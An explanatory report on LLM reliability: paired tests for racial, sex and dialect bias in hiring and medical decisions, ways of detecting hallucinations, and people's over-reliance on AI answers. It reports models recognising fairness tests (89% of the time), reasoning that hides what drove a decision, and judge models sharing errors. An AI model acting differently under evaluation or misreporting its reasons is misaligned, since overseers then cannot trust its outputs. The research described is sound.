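When a model helps to screen job applications or recommend medical tests, someone can miss out on an interview or a scan because of bias. Researchers have tested models for bias by race, sex, dialect and income, with conflicting results. Older models sometimes favoured White or male applicants. Many later ones favour Black or female applicants or show no clear gap, at least when only the applicant's name is changed. However, some of the same models have shown bias against minorities in response to dialect and hobbies.

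### The paired test

Real applicants differ in many ways, so a lower interview rate for one group does not by itself show bias. To test for bias, economists send employers fictitious applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the name. Researchers test models the same way. They submit one file several times, changing only a name, pronoun, dialect or stated group, and compare the recommendations.

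Suppose an agency submits 1,000 applications, each once under a typically White name and once under a typically Black name. The model recommends interviews for 520 of the White versions and 480 of the Black ones, so the rates are 52% and 48%. Pairs in which both versions get the same answer cancel out. If only the White version succeeded in 70 pairs and only the Black version in 30, McNemar's test, a standard check on paired results, gives:

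(|70 − 30| − 1)² ÷ (70 + 30) = 15.2

If the name made no difference, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. With 300 and 260 pairs instead of 70 and 30, the rates would still be 52% and 48%, but the result would be 2.7, so chance could explain the gap.

In a pool with 10,000 applicants from each group, a gap of four percentage points means 400 fewer interviews for Black applicants. Here the gap makes each Black applicant about 8% less likely to get an interview. If the employer interviewed only 2% of Black applicants and 6% of the other group, the same four-point gap would make each Black applicant two thirds less likely to get one.

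The gap also understates how many people the name affects, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the first version of the example, the name changed the answer in 100 pairs, but the net difference was only 40. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name isn't helped when someone else gains one because of theirs.

### Hiring

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports this test on 14 models, using fictitious candidates for real entry-level jobs in the US. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of White and Black names, answering only yes or no to whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names. The results for men and women followed a similar pattern, as seen in these five models.

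| Model | Race favoured (gap in points) | Sex favoured (gap in points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White (2.12) | Men (1.92) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black (1.04) | Women (2.12) |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black (0.67) | Women (0.18) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black (0.37) | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

The largest racial gap was 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black names, from Llama 3.1 8B. That model gave the two names different answers in about 15% of pairs. It accepted only the applicant with the Black name in roughly 2,180 pairs, and only the applicant with the White name in 1,460. Some of these differences may reflect individual names rather than race, but treating an applicant differently because of a particular name is no fairer.

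Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and then back towards it. That is plausible, but they did not examine how any of the models were trained, and their evidence for the starting point comes from a single model.

A test of newer models found no clear gaps. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged job and loan applications, and emergency patients waiting for care, with only the name changed. They rated each file from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four files. About two of the 36 planned comparisons would look significant by chance alone. After correcting for this, Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences. The shortlisting rates for Black and White job applicants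 differed by only 0.2 points.

This doesn't prove that the models are fair. The test used only 12 files in each field and 40 names, and the models mostly ran without reasoning. Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial gaps to some results to test their method. It reliably detected the larger gaps but not the smallest, which were about the size of the gaps researchers disagree about.

Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. A later study tested for this reversal in hiring, lending and emergency care and did not find it. The job candidate whose file came first of four gained 0.11 places on average, which was comparable to or larger than any demographic effect on the rankings. An employer can address this order effect by shuffling the files and running the ranking several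 times.

Models can also recognise a fairness test. When the four files were identical apart from the names, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also ranked the files equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show whether the models treat races differently. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on files of varying quality, which the models spontaneously described as a fairness test only 2% of the time. If a vendor shows a buyer that its model gives four identical résumés equal scores, that is very weak evidence that the model is fair.

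Equal interview rates also don't guarantee equal pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each résumé had 12 versions, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The models answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. Differences by race were less consistent.

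Part of this gap came from the wording. The male versions used descriptions such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the female versions used "empathetic" and "people manager". Keita and colleagues repeated the test on 300 résumés and four models, using the same descriptions for both sexes. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the models when they acted as the recruiter, but in only one when they acted as the senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. A woman might therefore be slightly more likely than a man to get an interview but still receive a lower offer, although neither experiment tested both steps.

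### Dialect

The way a person writes is a stronger clue to their race than their name is. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner began "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models what the writer was like, what job would suit them, or how a court should treat them.

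The 12 model versions, up to GPT-4, linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a social media post, they chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the post was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures do not estimate the effect on real sentences, since no court decides a case on one post, but they show that dialect alone could change a model's recommendation.

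When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which had not learned from human feedback. The feedback had made the stated opinions more positive but had not clearly changed the associations with dialect, much as post-training had left hidden prejudice in GPT-4's word associations.

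Later models still show dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in standard English got better scores on average, mostly by small to moderate amounts. The gaps in how articulate the writer seemed were among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations. When the model saw both tweets together, most of the gaps grew, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports similar negative associations with German dialects, which also affected the models' decisions.

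Differences in the tests may explain why these results differ from those of Vohra and Ravikiran, whose models treated identical files equally when they saw them together. In the dialect test, the texts differ, which gives a model something to rank. That test also used older models, and Vohra and Ravikiran warn that their results for names may not carry over to dialect. A benefits assistant might treat everyone alike when it reads only typed forms, but still summarise applicants' own letters unevenly.

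### Medicine and social care

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases. Each case appeared once without the patient's background and 23 times with one, such as "Black", "transgender" or "low-income". The models decided how urgent the case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health. The final version of the study, published in 2025, used 1,000 cases and 32 backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*).

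The differences in urgency were small. In the earlier version, the models rated Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients as urgent 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than patients with no stated background. The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and were more likely to recommend no further tests for low-income patients.

The largest differences were in mental health assessments, which the models recommended roughly six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. If a man with chest pain gets a psychiatric referral because his file mentions a husband, the extra referral does not make his care better.

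Some of these differences may be justified. A doctor might keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover, and that would not be bias under the definition used here. Choosing a scan by income when the symptoms are identical is much harder to justify. The direction of the differences also varies by model and task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that Qwen, one of three Chinese models tested, recommended more transfers for uninsured patients but suggested that women needed less pain medication.

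A model can also influence care when it only summarizes records. Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* compared summaries of male and female versions of the same London care records. The two versions contained the same information, but Google's Gemma used terms for physical health problems about 5% more often for men. It used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. One man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary of the female version mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

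Gemma mostly left things out rather than making them up. Rickman searched the summaries from all four models in the study for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses in about 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma's summaries of women were more positive, but that doesn't necessarily mean women would be treated better. Councils allocate care by need, so the harsher summary could get a man more help. For the benefits applicant, a harsh summary would mean less help.

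Tools that measure bias can be biased too. Rickman tried three programs that score how positive a text is. One gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records, so he dropped it.

### Remedies

Removing the name from a résumé often fails to hide the candidate's ethnicity or sex, because other details reveal them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés for jobs in Singapore. None contained a name, but most listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a particular ethnicity and sex. The models scored at least 0.92 out of 1 when asked to identify the candidate's ethnicity. Removing the languages lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.97 to 0.13. Hobbies and activities revealed the candidate's sex.

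These details also changed the results. The models tended to favour candidates with the markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, even though all candidates for a job had the same qualifications. Gao and colleagues found a different pattern with names. The markers came from stereotypes, such as building computers for men and baking for women, so most real résumés would probably give weaker clues. An employer could delete the hobbies, but couldn't always delete the languages, because some jobs require a second one.

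Instructions to be fair that work in simple tests can fail in realistic ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried four such instructions, from a reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With a short prompt and a résumé, these kept the racial gap close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from about 2 points to 11. Women were also favoured over men, though usually by less.

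Removing the language about diversity on Meta's page left the gap about the same. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording their instructions made no difference to newer models, but they did not add a real company's details, so their result does not rule out the problem.

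A model's stated reasons do not reliably reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or sex changed, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned either. Tan and colleagues found that asking for an explanation could increase the gaps. An officer who reads a sensible explanation for a rejection therefore can't tell whether the same file would have been accepted under another name.

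Karvonen and Marks had more success with changes inside the model. They gave it texts about people of different races and averaged its internal values for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that corresponds to race, and they found one for sex in the same way. While the model reads a résumé, a program then changes its internal values v:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the direction, v · u is the résumé's position along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the groups average 3 and 1, every résumé moves to 2 along that direction, and the rest of its information stays the same.

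This reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although Karvonen and Marks had derived the direction from other material. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Developers of commercial assistants can make this change, but their customers can't. The experiments compared only Black with White applicants and men with women, so every other characteristic, such as age or disability, would need its own test.

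Retraining has given more mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both tweets in a pair the same scores. When the model rated the tweets separately, the gap between their scores shrank for about half the traits and grew for others, including rudeness and intelligence. The gap often grew when the model compared the tweets directly. Instructions to be fair sometimes worked better, but their effect varied from run to run.

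### Are people any fairer?

People who read applications are biased too, so a model with a small gap between groups could still be an improvement. In an experiment Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004, employers in Boston and Chicago contacted applicants with White-sounding names 50% more often than otherwise identical applicants with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, or 1.6 after adjusting for the employer and type of job.

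Gao and colleagues copied the method of that later experiment, so the results can be roughly compared. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points was about as large as the human one, while most of the later models had smaller gaps in the opposite direction. But the models judged new fictitious candidates, whom no recruiters assessed. The recruiters also believed their applicants were real, whereas the models received a short prompt and had to answer in one word. The comparison suggests that later models are not more biased against Black names than employers are, but it doesn't establish that replacing a recruiter with a model would make hiring fairer.

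For dialect, the older evidence suggests that people are less biased than models. Hofmann and colleagues found that the models' associations with African American English were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments going back to 1933. However, people may hide such views in a survey, whereas the dialect test was designed to reveal them indirectly.

A model that favours Black or female applicants applies the same preference at employers that discriminate and at those that don't, and a paragraph about company culture can change how strong the preference is. This makes it a poor way to correct for past discrimination. Gao and colleagues argue that a preference in either direction fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

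A biased manager affects applicants at one company, while a biased model can affect applicants at every company that uses it. But an employer can test a model thousands of times before using it, which is impossible with a manager. If changing the name alters the decision in 6% of pairs, as it did for GPT-3.5-turbo, the employer needs about 2,300 pairs to measure the gap in outcomes between the groups to within one percentage point. The pairs should use the employer's own prompt and typical files, including applicants' letters, because a model that passes with a bare résumé may fail with a fuller application.

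## Can software catch the errors before anyone acts on them?

An office could use a second program to flag doubtful answers from its AI assistant before they reach the officer. Such programs catch many errors, but they also flag many true statements, and they do worst on errors that the model makes every time.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a detector catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the true claims. It flags 40 errors and 95 true claims, so about 70% of its 135 flags are false alarms. It misses the other 10 errors, which remain among the 865 unflagged claims. The error rate among those claims is 1.2% instead of 5%, but the detector helps only if somebody checks all 135 flagged claims.

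The flags become less reliable as the assistant improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims are false, the same detector flags 8 errors and 99 true claims, so about one flag in 13 is right.

Most detectors produce a score, and the office chooses how high it must be to flag an answer. Researchers often compare detectors by how often they rank a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one (the "ranking score" below). Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, as with the tests for outdated facts.

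### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest check is to ask the model for its confidence and hold back answers below some level. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. Some questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The score was the average of:

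(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a claim made with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a model can do well partly by answering correctly.

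A model that does well on one such test may still be badly calibrated on other work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values off charts and state their confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 98% confidence, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini only 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, with an average confidence of 89%. An office that had a person check every answer below 90% confidence would probably check many correct answers from Fable 5 and miss many wrong ones from Gemini.

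Errors in judgements about people may be even harder to catch. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether a particular answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Confidence depended mostly on which model had answered.

### Asking the same question several times

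A model that is guessing often gives a different answer when asked again, as a chatbot did with Adam Kalai's birthday. But two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore put answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then measure how widely the answers spread across the groups:

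semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and Σ means the sum over all groups. Suppose the system asks ten times whether new residents must wait for food benefits. Five answers say 90 days, three say 30 days and two say there is no wait. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum. If all ten answers agree, the result is 0 and the answer passes, whether they all say there is no wait or all give the invented 90-day rule.

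Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method had an average ranking score of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a similar measure that ignores meaning. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are old. The method can also group answers wrongly. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and so flagged a correct one. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not help with errors a model makes consistently.

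Newer models seem to make many such errors. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of tasks, from trivia to handwritten cheques. In 39% to 99% of the hallucinated cases, depending on the set, all the sampled answers fell into a single group, so the entropy was zero. For GPT-5.4, the ranking scores were between 0.48 and 0.62. Part of the reason may be that the study grouped answers using a numerical measure of similarity, which can lump together two answers that differ in a single figure. A version that kept the degrees of similarity, instead of sorting answers into groups, scored 0.75 on financial summaries and 0.77 on cheques, where the standard version did no better than guessing.

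*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Errors that changed between attempts were much rarer in larger models, but errors that a model repeated in every attempt were not. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, had ranking scores of 0.82 to 0.92 on the changing errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones.

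Rewording the question exposes some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is reworded without changing its meaning from errors that recur however it is worded. It calls the recurring errors "confabulations", whereas Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors that vary by chance. A buyer considering a "confabulation detector" should therefore ask which kind of error it detects.

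### Checking claims against sources

Software can also compare the answer with documents. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that a verdict on a whole answer can miss one false claim among many true ones. Many checkers therefore split the answer into single claims and compare each with a source. The splitting works well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 extracted claims and found that one distorted the original answer and that the program had failed to extract three others.

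Software is less reliable at comparing a claim with the evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes checkers that approved a compound claim because the evidence supported part of it, and warns about evidence from the wrong date. For example, a checker could approve "the limit for a family of three is $2,888 in November 2026" after finding last year's notice, which supports everything except the date.

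The links in an assistant's answer only show where to look, though readers may assume that somebody has already made this comparison. Some links don't even do that. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined web addresses cited by ten older systems. Between 3% and 13% didn't work and had left no trace in a large archive of the web, so they had probably never existed. Software can largely fix this. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker, the share of broken links fell from between 5% and 16% to below 1%.

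The checker does not test whether a working page supports the claim. For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports. For the 11 commercial models, over 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Raising the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported claims from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4.

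Some of these failures may come from the test, which applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. A claim can also have support elsewhere. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the link directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Many other claims had support in a different link in the same answer, or in a page that the system had found but not cited, and some had no support.

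Finally, the source itself may be wrong or out of date, and a link to the old SNAP notice would pass all three tests.

### Checkers that accuse genuine papers

References to research papers should be easier to check, because databases list most papers. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built *HALLMARK* to test programs that check references. It contains 2,526 references, some genuine and others with faults such as an invented title or the wrong authors. It covers only the details of each reference, not whether the paper supports the claim it is cited for. The last column of the table shows what share of the programs' flags would be right if 2% of references were fake, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for an academic conference.

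| Checker | Fake references caught | Genuine references flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the paper's identifier (DOI) | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of correct flags among the independent checkers, at about one in six, but it missed more than half of the fakes.

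Models with early knowledge cutoffs often mistake new papers for invented ones. On genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which have later cutoffs, wrongly flagged only 12% and 7% of these papers. This may be because the papers were in their training data, in which case they will have the same problem with papers published after their own cutoffs.

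Searching databases did not solve the problem, because no database is complete and the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. Database records can also be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 references in computing education papers whose listed authors did not seem to match the publisher's database. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the database was wrong. The researchers called a reference invented only if repeated searches by hand found no such publication and some of its details were demonstrably false. By that standard, the number of invented references at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

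A better design uses fixed rules to compare each reference with several databases and sends only the unclear cases to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, this design caught 99% of the fake references in *HALLMARK* and flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. The same researchers developed the rules alongside the test, so these results are probably the best case. Even so, if 2% of references were fake, only about one in three flagged references would be fake.

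### Asking a second model

An office can also use a second model to check the answer. This helps only if the second model doesn't make the same mistake. Two models trained on the same outdated county websites may both give the old income limit, in which case their agreement is no evidence that the limit is current.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give the chance that both models accept a false claim:

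p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the written answers of open models, both accept 2.1%. In the worst case, the weaker model catches nothing that the better one misses, and both accept 5%.

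Picking a model from another family helps little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the verdicts from the models' internal values, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the values. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they shared a family.

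Good models also share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. When models graded other models' answers, they overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

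Adding more judges does not get around this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to checking a claim against a source. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the number of independent votes they were worth was:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

When all nine judges on the panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people. People also disagree about some of the sentences, so a few of these errors may be fair disagreements. Still, the panel did no better than its best single member.

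Voting among models cannot give the right answer to a question that all of them get wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them got the same 17 wrong. If the models give different wrong answers, their disagreement can still alert a user. Agreement on the same wrong answer is more dangerous, but in some subjects it is rare. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Four of the six errors came from conventions or rules of thumb that the models shared.

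A second model can catch some of the errors that repeated questioning misses. Tan, Sun and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Disagreement between two models is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but both models can make the same error, so agreement doesn't remove the need to check.

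### Errors that pass all of these checks

Elbadry and colleagues found that methods based on confidence or consistency were close to useless for detecting outdated facts, so these often get through. Bias is even harder to detect. A claim checker would pass the harsh summary of the applicant's file because it matches the record, and if the model describes her this way every time, asking it again won't reveal the bias.

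A second model used to check the first may share its bias. For *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models gave a total of 12,000 answers to questions about the world's writing systems. Their errors were skewed in nearly the same directions, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 between pairs of models. The subject is far from food benefits, but the result shows how a bias can go unnoticed when every model available to check for it has the same bias.

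Claim checkers also examine only what a summary contains, so they miss what it leaves out. A second model may not notice the omission either. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and people chose when each picked out a fifth of a text. One pair of models shared 62% of their choices, while two human readers shared 29%. Most pairs of models from different companies shared less than 62%, but still more than the readers did. If one model summarizes a case file and leaves out a detail that a caseworker would want, another may well approve the summary.

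When employers use models that make similar judgements, they can all reject the same applicants. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently and at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but anyone whom the models misjudged in the same way would have had no chance of an interview elsewhere.

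## Do people notice when an AI answer is wrong?

When software fails to catch a wrong answer, only the person reading it still can. To catch an outdated income limit, the benefits officer would have to doubt a figure that looks official and matches what she remembers from last year. In experiments, people miss many such errors and also reject much correct advice.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

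Over-reliance means acting on AI output more than its accuracy warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour rather than an attitude. A doctor who copies an AI assistant's answer because the waiting room is full is over-relying on it, even if they distrust it. Ignoring correct advice is the opposite mistake, under-reliance. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice.

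To measure whether people notice wrong AI answers, researchers need to know what each person would have answered alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. They then showed the physicians the answer and sources from an assistant that searches medical literature, and let them change their answers. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or the assistant's answer was right, but not both.

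| | Followed the assistant | Did not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong | 110 (appropriate reliance) | 61 (under-reliance) |
| Assistant wrong, physician right | 17 (over-reliance) | 31 (appropriate rejection) |

Across all 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the assistant than without it. But in the 48 decisions where the assistant contradicted a correct answer, physicians gave that answer up 35% of the time. These decisions were too few for the losses to change overall accuracy much.

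A careful reader and a careless one can have the same accuracy. Suppose two officers ask an assistant the same 100 questions, and it answers 90 correctly. The first officer accepts every answer and gets 90 right. The second corrects five of the ten wrong answers but also replaces five right answers with wrong ones, and so also gets 90 right. If the vendor then raises the assistant's accuracy to 98%, the first officer's accuracy also rises to 98%, although that officer still hasn't caught any errors.

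*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the suggested figures by hand. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to enter corrections let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. In the simplest comparison it was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. A manager who tracked only accuracy would not have seen the increase in missed errors and would have had no reason to drop the extra step.

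### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Whether people notice a wrong answer depends partly on how easy the error is to see. In the trial by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of mistyped figures, about 77% of figures that were in the table but belonged to a different year or type of emission, and only 31% of figures that broke a rule about what to count, even though the rules were on the screen. An outdated income limit resembles a figure from the wrong year, except that the participants had the correct figure in front of them, while the officer would have to find the current notice.

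People do worse when a chatbot gives a wrong answer that already seems right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The paper distinguishes this from deliberately handing over part of a task, as people do with a calculator. Its experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

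In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77% against 65% on average), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

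The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the same wrong answers without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it is an average that includes people who never opened the chatbot.

Professional knowledge and training in AI do not prevent people from missing AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that studied *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group's first-choice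 diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the group that received error-free advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted the model.

Both groups had advice, so part of this gap may reflect the good advice that one group didn't get on three of its cases. The trial shows that physicians did worse with flawed advice than with good advice, but not that they did worse than they would have without advice.

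### Why do people miss the errors?

Readers who don't know a subject have to judge an answer largely by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, using the same ranking score as the tests of error detectors. The participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

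In a further experiment, participants had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, but the extra length did not help them tell which answers were right. Newer models may express uncertainty differently from those tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), but a reader without specialist knowledge still has little besides the wording to judge an answer by.

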